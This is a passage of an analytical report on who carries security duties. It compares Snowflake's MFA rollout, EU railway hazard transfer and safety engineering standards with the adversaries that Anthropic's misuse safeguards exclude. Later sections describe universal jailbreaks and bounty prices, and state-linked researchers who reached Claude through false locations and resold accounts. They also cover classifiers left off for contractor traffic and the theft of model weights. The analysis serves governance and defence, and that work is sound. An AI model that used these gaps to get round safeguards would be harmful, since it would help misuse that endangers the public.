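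The change took more than two years. Snowflake first promised to block password-only sign-in by November 2025. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* gives a later timetable. The company moved the final date in that timetable from August to October 2026 after customers said the stages were too complex. Trial accounts are exempt, as are reader accounts, which let outsiders view data that a customer shares with them.

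Part of the difficulty was that programs also sign in to Snowflake, and a program cannot type in a code from a phone. Keboola's *Action Required*, a notice from a software company whose customers use Snowflake, warned that older connections would stop working if they still relied on passwords. Snowflake therefore had to offer programs other ways to sign in. It also built a tool, announced in Snowflake's *Feb 12, 2026* (2026), that finds users who do not meet the new rules, tells administrators how to fix the problem, and lets customers extend some of their deadlines. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* explained that a password alone no longer gave the protection that many of the company's customers demanded.

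ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, has made a similar change. Its *MFA enforcement timeline* (2026) gives a customer's internal users who sign in with a password 30 days to set up MFA. The customer can extend this to at most 90 days.

A provider can take back a duty in this way when it controls the product and can apply one rule to everybody. Similarly, if many deployers leave an optional safeguard off, an AI developer that runs the model on its own servers can make the safeguard compulsory instead of writing to them again. It can't do this with a model that deployers download and run themselves.

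### What only the customer can do

Some duties are hard for a provider to take over because they depend on what the customer knows. An employee who downloads a whole database at two in the morning may be stealing it or running a routine backup. In the terms for its monitoring tool, Snowflake has customers acknowledge that it cannot tell legitimate activity from illegitimate. Its contract also warns that its staff may be unable to see the content of customers' data. The customer knows who has left the company, which contractor still needs access and which tables hold medical records. To take over these duties, a provider would have to learn far more about its customers' business than many of them would accept.

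Customers may also have good reasons to set up their systems differently. AWS presents customers' control over their own systems as a source of flexibility. A rule that suits most customers can break a working system for others, as Keboola's users had reason to fear.

These are strong reasons to let customers decide who should have access, but much weaker reasons to let them decide whether a password alone is enough. A provider can require a second proof of identity without knowing anything about the data or the employee, so it can enforce multi-factor authentication (MFA) while the customer chooses the users.

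Google Cloud reports that attackers now get round multi-factor authentication (MFA) by deceiving people. The remaining defence is to notice unusual activity on an account. Snowflake states that it does not monitor users' activity for this and has no responsibility to do so. The contract leaves that work to the customer, and if the customer does not do it, a thief who has got past MFA may go unnoticed.

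## How other industries make the recipient agree

Snowflake's customers accepted all their security duties at once by signing a contract. On European railways, a company that passes on a hazard needs an answer from the recipient about that particular hazard before treating it as dealt with.

Railways do this because some hazards are beyond the control of any one company. *Clarification Note on Safe Integration* (Jovicic, 2020), written for the EU Agency for Railways (ERA), explains that a single company used to run almost everything on a country's railway. Since the EU opened the market, one company may build a train, another operate it and a third manage the track. A collection of model risk assessments (ERA, 2022) gives the example of the equipment that measures how far a train has travelled. The manufacturer can test its algorithms in a laboratory with simulated signals, but to validate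 the equipment fully it needs real wheels on real rails, so it depends on the train operator and the track manager.

### The rule on transferred hazards

The first annex of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) treats a transferred hazard as controlled only once the recipient has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution. A manufacturer that e-mails its customer a list of hazards has therefore started the transfer but not completed it.

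In 2015 the Commission amended the regulation to bring application conditions under the same rule. These are duties supplied with a component, which its user must meet for the component's safety claim to hold. Suppose a manufacturer shows that a failure which could lead directly to a catastrophic accident will happen at most once in a billion operating hours. For the risk to be acceptable, the manufacturer must also identify the conditions for integrating the equipment safely, enter them in its hazard record and, with agreement, transfer them to whoever has to demonstrate safe integration.

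The European Commission's consolidated regulation currently contains this amended text, and a revision is in preparation. In *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) recommended rewording the regulation to leave less room for interpretation, but did not propose changing the process in the annex. The Commission has presented a draft mandate for the review, according to the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen. The British rail standards body RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) is due for review in late 2026, after an updated regulation comes out, according to a 2026 note on the guidance.

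The full process applies only to significant changes. Unless national rules settle whether a change is significant, the company making it decides, using expert judgement on criteria such as novelty, complexity and the worst credible result of a failure. If it decides the change is not significant, it only has to keep documents justifying that decision. A company that expects trouble getting agreement therefore has some incentive to call a change minor. Jovicic maintains that companies must demonstrate safe integration whether or not the change is significant, though his note is not legally binding.

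### One hazard in two records

ERA's collection follows several hazards from a manufacturer to the companies that take them on. The agency wrote it for the regulation's 2009 predecessor, which had almost the same rule on transfers. The records are illustrations rather than documents from a real project.

The manufacturer in the example makes on-board equipment that supervises a train's speed. The first hazard in its record is that somebody sets the train's maximum speed too high, which could happen if maintenance staff configure the equipment wrongly or a driver enters the wrong data. The manufacturer doesn't employ these people, so it names the railway undertaking, the company that runs the trains, as the party in charge. It specifies a procedure for approving the configuration data and another for drivers to follow when they enter data. It then marks the hazard as controlled and exported.

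A second record lists only the hazards that the manufacturer passes on. For each one, it repeats the hazard, its causes and the two measures, and adds a column for the recipient's comments. In that column, the operator explains that the configuration depends on the train's physical characteristics, that the operator coordinates the safety margins with the track manager, and that staff load the data under the manufacturer's procedure. The operator also trains its drivers and evaluates them against a named procedure.

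An assessor can learn more from this reply than from a signature. The operator directly answers the point about drivers. On configuration, it explains how the data reaches the equipment but does not identify a procedure for approving the data, which is the measure the manufacturer had specified. An assessor who compares the two columns can see the difference and ask about it.

The comments column is one way to record agreement. ERA also suggests citing the recipient's own evidence, or holding a meeting and keeping the minutes. The operator then copies the hazard into its own record, uses the equipment within the restrictions, and verifies that it does so. It maintains that record for as long as it runs the system, often around 30 years for railway equipment.

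Some hazards have to be split between companies. The equipment calculates speed from the diameter of the wheels, so an outdated figure can make a train run too fast. The operator takes on the risk that its staff forget to update the figure, while the manufacturer keeps the risk that its procedure for loading the data is faulty. In another entry, a train enters a line without trackside signals at 160 km/h while its on-board equipment is inactive. The track manager must keep trains without working equipment off the line, and the operator must train its drivers for the transition, which each can do without waiting for the other.

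### Limits on what a company can pass on

Sometimes an operator accepts a restriction because the manufacturer has not finished a safety feature. If the manufacturer plans to add the feature later, ERA advises it to keep the hazard open in its own record until then, even while the operator follows the restriction.

If the feature is never going to arrive, the manufacturer can leave it marked as not validated, so that engineers who later use the system as a model for another project do not overlook the gap. Or it can rewrite the system's description to make the restriction part of its scope. The second option resembles narrowing a misuse argument, but it also requires anyone who later uses the system as a model to either observe the same restriction or carry out a further risk assessment for the difference.

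The EU Agency for Railways (ERA) rejects some transfers even if the recipient is willing. New trains have to meet the EU's technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs), and an applicant whose train falls short may propose conditions on its use instead. According to ERA's *Mitigation of non-compliances with TSIs with conditions for use and other restrictions* (2022), the agency will generally refuse this outside a few listed cases, even when the shortfall comes from the applicant's contract with its customer. The applicant should change the design or request a formal exemption. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from using a clause in its terms of use in place of a safeguard it could build.

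An independent assessor checks the process, including, Jovicic explains, whether the company making the change has identified every risk it shares with others and who has to control each one. The company usually appoints the assessor itself, and it may disagree with the assessor's conclusions if it justifies this in writing. It must also sign a declaration that all identified hazards are under control. Once the trains are running, the operator audits its own use of the method and the national safety authority supervises it.

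### Application conditions in three standards

Engineering standards cover a more common situation, in which a supplier sells the same component to many customers and cannot negotiate every hazard with each one.

**EN 50129** covers the safety of railway signalling electronics. The supplier's safety case must list safety-related application conditions, which may concern installation, configuration, operation or maintenance. An integrator that builds the supplier's product into a larger system must show, for each condition, either that its own system fulfils it or that it has included the condition in the list it gives to its own customer.

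A condition that the integrator cannot meet therefore moves up a level. For example, a circuit board might need a cabinet that stays below a certain temperature. The maker of the signalling system cannot guarantee this, so it passes the condition to the railway that will own the building. The railway has nobody to pass the condition to, so if it cannot cool the room, somebody has to change the design or control the hazard another way.

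A chipmaker often designs a microcontroller before any carmaker has chosen it. **ISO 26262**, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a component a safety element out of context. The chipmaker guesses what a future car will need and documents the guesses as assumptions, for example that other electronics will cut the power within ten milliseconds of a fault signal.

The integrator must then show that each assumption holds in the actual vehicle. If one does not, the integrator analyses the effect of the mismatch. Unless the mismatch turns out to be harmless, the carmaker has to change the vehicle's design or the chipmaker has to change the chip.

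When the supplier and customer know each other, ISO 26262 requires a development interface agreement, which sets out who will do which safety work. A chip sold from a catalogue is developed without one. Most AI models are more like the catalogue chip, because the developer trains them before it knows who will deploy them. Some researchers have proposed supplying AI models with application conditions too.

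**IEC 61508** is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when pressure in a chemical plant gets too high. The supplier of a compliant component provides a safety manual that describes what the component does, how it can fail, how often it is likely to fail and the limits on its use. The integrator has to stay within those limits and use the failure rates to show that the whole system is reliable enough.

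A short calculation shows what happens when a plant cannot meet a condition. For a simple system with one valve, the average chance that the valve fails when the plant needs it is roughly

P = λT / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that only a test would reveal and T is the time between tests. Suppose λ is two failures per million hours and the safety claim relies on a test every year, or 8,760 hours. P is then about 0.9%, which is good enough for the second of the standard's four integrity levels. If the plant can stop for a test only once every three years, P rises to about 2.6%, and the system drops to the lowest level. The plant could fit a second valve, buy a more reliable one or stop more often. Otherwise it has to give up the claim to the higher level.

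Few misuse arguments could include a number like this for a deployer's duties. Reviewing suspicious accounts monthly instead of daily presumably raises the risk, but nobody has a failure rate to put into the formula.

### Medical devices and the user's ability to act

The person who takes on a medical device's risks may be a hospital technician or a patient at home. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this in its cybersecurity guidance for manufacturers seeking device approval, finalized in 2023 and since updated. Under the guidance, a manufacturer should transfer a security risk to users only when it knows all the relevant information, has assessed it and has communicated it to them, including any risks inherited from its own suppliers. The manufacturer should also consider what will happen when it stops supporting the device, and whether the user can manage the risk, particularly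 if the user is a patient.

The FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers describe each transferred risk in detail and consider including the resulting tasks in usability testing, to make sure the relevant type of user can carry them out. If a pump is safe only behind a correctly configured firewall, for instance, the manufacturer could give hospital technicians the instructions and watch them try to set one up. The guidance recommends only that manufacturers consider such testing, and it is not legally binding.

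Such a test can show that an instruction is too difficult before anybody relies on it. The same kind of test could have checked Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. But the technicians in the test volunteered, whereas a hospital with two overworked technicians may put off the firewall until next month. The FDA does not require the manufacturer to get the hospital's agreement, and its review of the application does not cover how each hospital runs its network.

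### The regimes compared

| Regime | Named | Told | Able | Agreed | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU railway regulation | Yes, for each hazard | Yes | Duties must stay within the recipient's control | Yes, for each hazard | Yes, by an independent assessor |
| EN 50129 | As the next integrator or the operator | Through the safety case | Integrator must show that it meets the condition or passes it on | Not separately | Through assessment of the integrator's safety case |
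| ISO 26262, component out of context | As whoever integrates the component | Through documented assumptions | Integrator tests each assumption against the vehicle | Only once the companies make an agreement | Through assessment of the vehicle's safety, depending on the level of risk |
| IEC 61508 | As whoever uses the component | Through the safety manual | Integrator must design within the limits | Not separately | Through assessment of the complete system |
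| FDA guidance | As a type of user | Through labelling | Manufacturer should consider usability tests | No | FDA reviews the manufacturer's evidence but not each user's practice |

Only the railway regulation requires agreement on each hazard, which is feasible because each project involves a few companies that all know each other. The three engineering standards rely instead on the integrator's own safety case. An integrator can't properly finish that case if it ignores a condition, so it has a reason to read the list of conditions even though nobody asked for its agreement. Deployers of AI models usually have no safety case to finish, so they lack that reason.

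### How conditions get lost

Requiring an integrator to account for every condition creates its own burden. Bitsch, Feucht and Gough, writing in 2009 about their work at the signalling company Thales, warned that a large number of application conditions can be very hard to manage, and that ambiguous wording can lead a user to omit the intended measure. The carry-forward rule in EN 50129 can make the lists longer. If a system contains 30 components with 20 conditions each, its builder starts with 600, and the operator receives every condition the builder passes on, along with those from other systems.

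ERA tries to limit the second problem by advising companies to word each hazard and measure so that the recipient can understand it without the original safety analysis. The first problem is harder to fix, although a supplier can shorten the list by changing its product so that a condition is no longer needed, as Snowflake did when it stopped accepting passwords alone.

Conditions can also be lost between contracts. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its navigation unit used software from Ariane 4, which converted a value related to horizontal speed into a format with a fixed maximum. Engineers had left this conversion unprotected because the value could not exceed the maximum on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, so the value exceeded the maximum and the navigation unit shut down.

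The inquiry board found that partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided which values to protect. They had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody working from it would have seen the conflict. The mass of project documents had in effect unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. Agreement did not help, because the parties had not compared the assumption with the rocket that would depend on it. The railway rule is stricter, since the recipient has to evaluate the risk as well as agree to the solution.

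The evidence of failure on the railways is more general. Jovicic says many companies wrongly treat safe integration as a question of whether the parts are technically compatible, so their demonstrations vary in completeness. Michiels and Spanhoff, who drew on workshops with safety authorities and industry bodies, conclude that the sector still struggles to apply the underlying risk standards after 20 years of EU legislation. They recommend training with concrete examples in railway experts' own languages, and caution that more complex law may not improve practice.

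One of ERA's examples, the record for a reorganisation of track maintenance, lists uncertainty over roles between the maintenance company and the infrastructure manager as a hazard in itself. The remedy is to map every point where their work meets and define who is responsible for it. Regional directors are in charge of this, and a safety manager has to verify it.

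## Which threats frontier AI misuse arguments leave out

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states which adversaries it does not expect its safeguards to stop, but it seldom names anyone who should stop them instead. A railway hazard record, by contrast, names the company responsible for each hazard. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have their own frameworks, which may exclude different threats.

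In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a deployment standard, meant to keep people from getting dangerous help through an account, and a security standard, meant to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. In February 2026 Anthropic reassessed these protections for later models in a risk report. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out the company's plans for when models become more capable. The table lists exclusions from these documents and from the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

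| Adversary or route left out | Reason given | Recipient named | Agreement recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| State programmes that target Anthropic to steal weights (Anthropic, May 2025) | Testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully help them do harm | None | None |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources (Anthropic, May 2025) | Testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully help them do harm | None | None |
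| Employees who can get access to the weights (Anthropic, May 2025) | Few people could do it, and mass misuse is likelier by other routes | None | None |
| Well-resourced teams seeking novel weapons (Anthropic, February 2026) | The model was not capable enough to help them, and wider blocking could hold back medical research | None in February; "policymakers" in the July policy | None |
| Chemical attacks, as a lower priority (Anthropic, February 2026) | A catastrophe would take many smaller attacks, which would give chances to detect them | None, though somebody has to do the detecting | None |
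| Risk from the industry as a whole (Anthropic, July 2026) | One developer cannot make the whole industry safe | Other frontier developers, and outside bodies that would govern them | None |
| Everyone except novices (Clymer and colleagues, May 2025) | Experts conclude from capability tests that the model adds no risk by other routes | None | None; the developer is imaginary |

Leaving the recipient column empty does no harm if the adversary gains nothing from the model, so whether an empty entry matters depends largely on whether the reason in the second column is right.

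### What a thief gains

Most safeguards against misuse run on the developer's servers. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, where the developer can't screen conversations with classifiers or close the account. In the calculation by Clymer and colleagues, the weeks a user would have spent getting round the safeguards fall to zero. A thief can also retrain the copy. Anthropic removed some material from the training data of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, to make the model less dangerous, but thought it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could undo this.

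The security standard calls for strong protection against most would-be thieves. Anthropic lists hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state-backed groups that attack widely without singling out a target. One measure limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, copying them out would take a long time, which gives the company longer to notice. An employee who needs access must also give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires.

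The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, whether they use a new method of attack or recruit somebody inside the company. It also excludes the ten or so non-state groups that could do the same.

Anthropic excludes "sophisticated" insiders for a different reason. It counts insiders as sophisticated if they have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Until 14 May 2025, shortly before Opus 4 came out, the policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, according to its change history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's main concern was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model, which it argues is more likely to result from a widely usable trick for getting past the safeguards than from theft. It adds that too few employees could steal the weights to change the level of risk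 much, though it does not claim that an insider would gain nothing from the model.

The argument about state programmes concerns what the thief gains, but a thief can also pass the weights on. A weapons programme that learns nothing from Claude could sell or leak its copy, and novices, whom the argument does cover, could then use the model without safeguards. In its February report, Anthropic judged it unlikely that a stolen copy would become widely available, because the weights are hard to steal and the thief would have to distribute them without Anthropic noticing and shutting the copy down.

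The difficulty of stealing the weights is least reassuring when the attackers are from groups outside the standard. In the same report, Anthropic describes the weights as hard for most attackers to steal, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". Shutting down a stolen copy would also depend on courts, hosting companies or police in the country where it was running, and none of them appears in the argument as a recipient of that duty.

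### Whether experts gain anything

The words "should confirm" make the exclusion of state programmes a prediction about test results. By May 2025, Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4. It published more evidence about experts in February 2026, when it examined the risk of novel chemical and biological weapons, which are engineered to be worse than known ones. It concluded that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced teams substantial help that would lead to a catastrophe.

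Some of the evidence supports this. In one trial, people with PhD-level expertise had to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their answers averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would rule out the dangerous capability. Specialists who tested the model over two days found that it invented references, was overconfident and could not consistently produce new biological ideas.

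Other results were less reassuring. The model scored 0.60 on questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs, although Anthropic regards this test as a weak signal. The specialists also generally agreed that the model made research faster and broader. In the calculation by Clymer and colleagues, an assistant adds risk only by saving time. A weapons team that would run out of money after two years benefits if a model saves it six months, even if the model produces no original ideas.

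The February finding therefore did not rule out any benefit to experts. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most to such teams. It also has to repeat the assessment as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers newer models, including Mythos 5.

Anthropic has since changed its threshold for novel weapons. In February, a model crossed it by giving significant help to teams such as moderately resourced groups with expert backing, for weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19. The July policy also covers smaller catastrophes, counting weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of Covid-19 or worse. But a model now crosses the threshold only when a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists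 it would otherwise need. A model that only made the team's existing specialist twice as fast might not cross it.

### Excluded adversaries with accounts

A state programme that cannot steal Claude can still try to sign up as a user. The deployment standard applies to such a user, but Anthropic designed the safeguards around people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who would need help over weeks or months. The main concern is universal jailbreaks, which are ways of writing requests that reliably get past the safeguards on many questions. Anthropic did not intend the safeguards to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, and its classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

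In February 2026 Anthropic was offering outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. A team with millions could outbid the company, but a novice in the example by Clymer and colleagues, who has less than $30,000 in total, could not. The imaginary developer in that example also buys jailbreaks on the black market, but only when the price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay, so more expensive ones remain available to richer buyers.

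Anthropic did plan for stronger opponents. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a February goal of finding jailbreaks in-house at least as well as all its bounty participants combined, so that it could eventually stay ahead of state-sponsored teams. Anthropic met the goal in October with an automated system, which it tested on its classifiers for biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases from biology in which researchers, several of them in state-supported programmes, used false locations or resold accounts to reach Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military institute to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed governments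 and other AI companies, but the operator of the service behind the accounts returned within days.

Two of the other cases involved venoms and toxins, and the classifier let most of that work through. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons. These researchers were experts working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons, and it is often impossible to tell which from the text of a request. The company concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it had vetted.

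Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not assert that any of the researchers intended harm. But the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a biosecurity expert who read the findings before publication, describing the cases as state-sponsored weapons developers using AI.

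The cases are also some evidence against the claim that experts gain nothing, since people rarely build relay networks and register false identities to reach a tool that doesn't help them. The gain may still be small. In a bird flu case, the classifiers kept the researcher on Anthropic's weaker models, and the company estimated that Claude had mainly saved clerical effort in planning studies and analysing data.

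### Exclusions that nobody announced

A misuse argument can also leave out an adversary because a safeguard is switched off somewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms.

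Outside vendors were responsible for vetting the contractors. By Anthropic's own account, many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable adversaries in its chemical and biological threat models.

Anthropic published its February risk report while the classifiers were still off. The report listed eight ways somebody might get sustained help with a weapon. Anthropic redacted one, and none of the other seven mentions contractors. Yet the company concluded that individuals and small teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

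Misuse arguments can also leave out whole classes of harm. The capability thresholds in Anthropic's July policy cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that sabotage their developers' work, and automated research. Cyberattacks and conventional weapons have no threshold of their own. Anthropic explains that the policy deals only with the most severe risks and that the company's usage policy covers others.

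Anthropic does act against these harms. In September it reported banning a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and it has since introduced classifiers for weapons development. It also found that the group had already built simulation tools that could run without Claude. But Anthropic's scaling policy contains no threshold for how much risk such users add.

### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

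GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from a research institute that studies AI governance, recalls that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten version of this voluntary framework. It now sets the company's own plans beside what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Three of the four thresholds bear on deliberate misuse:

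| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, through an account or stolen weights |
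| Replace the rare specialists that a well-resourced team needs for novel weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; share the most concerning threat pathways with policymakers | The same kind of argument for well-resourced teams, probably with much stronger security for weights |
| Automate AI research or greatly accelerate it | Research unusual security methods; log all critical AI development; improve tests of the safeguards | An argument that also covers users backed by leading states, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive |

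The right-hand column, which lists Anthropic's recommendations, includes the adversaries that the ASL-3 security standard left out. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The middle column, which lists Anthropic's own plans, mentions no such level for the same threshold. Anthropic expects to carry out these plans whatever other companies do, although it describes some of the goals behind them as public targets and not hard commitments. It says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. The difference between the two columns is risk that Anthropic has publicly described but not committed to removing.

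Anthropic's plan to inform policymakers is the closest its policy comes to passing an excluded threat to someone else. Anthropic says it will identify the most concerning specific pathways, write recommendations for early detection and response, and share this material. An official who received it would know what to look for, while readers of most exclusions don't learn this. But "policymakers" could mean a health ministry, a legislator or an intelligence agency. Anthropic does not ask them to reply in the policy, and they may lack the staff or legal powers to follow a recommendation. Anthropic also does not promise to change its own plans if nobody takes on the work.

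### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's reason for the split is that the danger to society depends on all frontier developers together. If a careful company stops to build better protections while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote in July that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

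The chikungunya case offers some support. The service that gave researchers covert access to Claude also used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could block those requests on Claude but not on the other company's model.

The argument also affects how a developer measures uplift. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and access to either raises a weapons team's chance of success from 5% to 8%. If one company withdraws its model, the team uses the other and its chance stays at 8%. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds nothing, although together the two models add three percentage points. A developer that relies on this comparison excludes the threat without naming an adversary.

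Anthropic places some limits on this reasoning. It commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what other companies' models already make possible. When the comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. In February, Anthropic said it estimated that the risk was low, both for what it adds itself and for an industry in which every developer had similar models and practices.

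One objection is that the argument can justify every developer waiting for the others, because the recommendations apply to all frontier developers and don't require any one of them to go first. Anthropic partly answers this with two conditional promises about its most capable models. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will at least match them. Neither promise applies when two companies are close and one is careless, and Anthropic itself decides which situation it is in.

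The argument also probably doesn't support all of the exclusions equally. It explains why a company might refuse to pause alone, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave weights exposed to a foreign intelligence service, because a company can improve its security while it continues to train models. Better security costs money and slows researchers down, so it does put a company under competitive pressure, but the company doesn't have to stop competing. If its model is the most capable one, a theft would also give the thief capabilities that no careless competitor could supply.

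Anthropic later showed that a developer could hold back without waiting for the whole industry. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy had always left it free to do so. The pause was narrower than the one in the original policy, which would also have covered development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He also proposed principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps.

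### Counting the experts

Anthropic's documents do not quantify the risk from excluded adversaries. The example by Clymer and colleagues includes a formula that can, but they apply it only to novices.

The paper's hypothetical developer checks users' identities, for instance through the US government's login service, so that a novice who loses an account has trouble opening another. A separate red team tests how long these checks would delay a novice. Staff review the worst cases and report those users to the authorities. The paper sets aside a further argument, that freely downloadable models might offset their own danger by making society more resilient.

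Identity checks and reports to the authorities would do less against an expert team working for a state. A state can issue genuine identity documents to its own staff, and the authorities who receive a report may work for the government that sent the user.

In a single expression, the developer's estimate of uplift is

U = a × D × ∫ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] f(t) dt

where p₁(t) is the chance of success after time t with the safeguarded assistant, and p₀(t) is the chance with no assistant. The other symbols stand for attempts (a), damage (D) and willingness to invest time (f), as before. Equation 2 in the paper appears to contain a misprint, with the curve for an unguarded assistant in place of p₀(t). That subtraction would measure what the safeguards achieve, so the version here follows the paper's definition in words.

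The following example uses invented numbers. It counts successful attacks a year and leaves out the damage from each.

| Group | Attempts a year | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, whom the argument covers | 100 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.02 |
| Expert teams, whom it excludes | 5 | 5% | 8% | 0.15 |

The developer reports 0.02 extra successes a year, or one every 50 years. The five expert teams add more than seven times as much, because they start with a much better chance of success, so a modest improvement produces more successes. If a successful expert team also does more damage than a successful novice, which is plausible for novel weapons, the gap in expected harm is even larger.

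A developer could defend the exclusion by showing that experts gain almost nothing. The five teams would add no more than the novices do only if the model raised their chance of success from 5% to at most 5.4%. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need nearly 50,000 attempts in each group to reliably detect a difference that small. Detecting even the rise from 5% to 8% would take about 1,000 attempts in each group. No developer can recruit that many weapons teams, so evidence for "no meaningful uplift" has to come from easier tasks and expert judgement. A handful of specialists who find the model unimpressive could easily miss an effect of this size.

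Suppose the experts do gain and the developer counts on a government agency to deal with them. The agency has a 50% chance of acting, and if it acts, it stops 80% of the extra successes. On average it prevents 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.06 successes a year and leaves 0.09. The true total is 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11, more than five times the developer's figure.

More generally, if q is the probability that the agency acts, the total is

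0.02 + 0.15 × (1 − 0.8q)

If society had decided to tolerate at most 0.05 extra successes a year, the real total would fall to that limit only if q were 1, meaning the agency acted every time. The developer's figure of 0.02, however, would look well below the limit.

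## What deployers and customers are asked to take on

Unlike the government agency in that calculation, deployers and customers have a contract with the developer. The developer can write duties against misuse into the contract, refuse to sell to anyone who rejects them, and close the account of a buyer that ignores them. How much it asks depends on how the buyer gets the model:

| Route to the model | What the buyer must do | What it agrees to | Who can check |
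|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Follow the usage policy and answer for its own users | Standard terms | The developer, by monitoring traffic |
| Vetted access with fewer safeguards | Prove who it is, state a purpose, keep to it and protect its account | Extra terms, sometimes including its own written answers | The developer, before and after approval |
| A partner's cloud | Follow the usage policy, while the cloud company protects the weights | Terms with the cloud company, the developer or both | The developer and the cloud company |
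| Downloaded weights | Follow the licence and add its own safeguards | A licence | Usually nobody |

### Ordinary accounts

Most buyers accept the developer's standard terms, which include a usage policy listing prohibited uses of the model. Anthropic committed to enforcing a policy against "catastrophic and high harm use cases" even for models that needed only its basic protections.

People who use a deployer's app often have no agreement with the company that trained the model, so the deployer passes the duties on to them. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, for example, made each customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what people did through the customer's application. The customer also had to indemnify OpenAI (cover its costs) if a third party brought a claim over use that broke the agreement.

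Terms like these assign a duty to a company and get its agreement, but they give it very little guidance on how to carry out that duty. Suppose a company runs a homework app on a developer's model, and one of its 40,000 users starts asking how to grow a pathogen. The company is answerable for that user, but it has to work out for itself whether to read conversations, which questions should worry it and whom to call. Snowflake's customers at least knew that they had to set rules for passwords. The indemnity gives the company a reason to care about misuse, but mainly misuse that somebody could trace to its app and sue over.

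Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a similar pattern in American software, where suppliers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users. They warn that this can undermine risk management when those responsible for it lack practical control.

A developer might not rely on ordinary customers to prevent the most dangerous misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out six measures: classifiers that block harmful exchanges as they happen, slower monitoring afterwards, controls on who can have an exemption, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, searches of black markets, and rapid repairs. None of them requires an ordinary customer to notice or stop anything. The usage policy matters more for harms the classifiers don't cover. At first, they covered only biological weapons. For other harms, the developer still has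 refusal training and its own enforcement, but a deployer that knows its users might see a problem first.

### Vetted users with fewer safeguards

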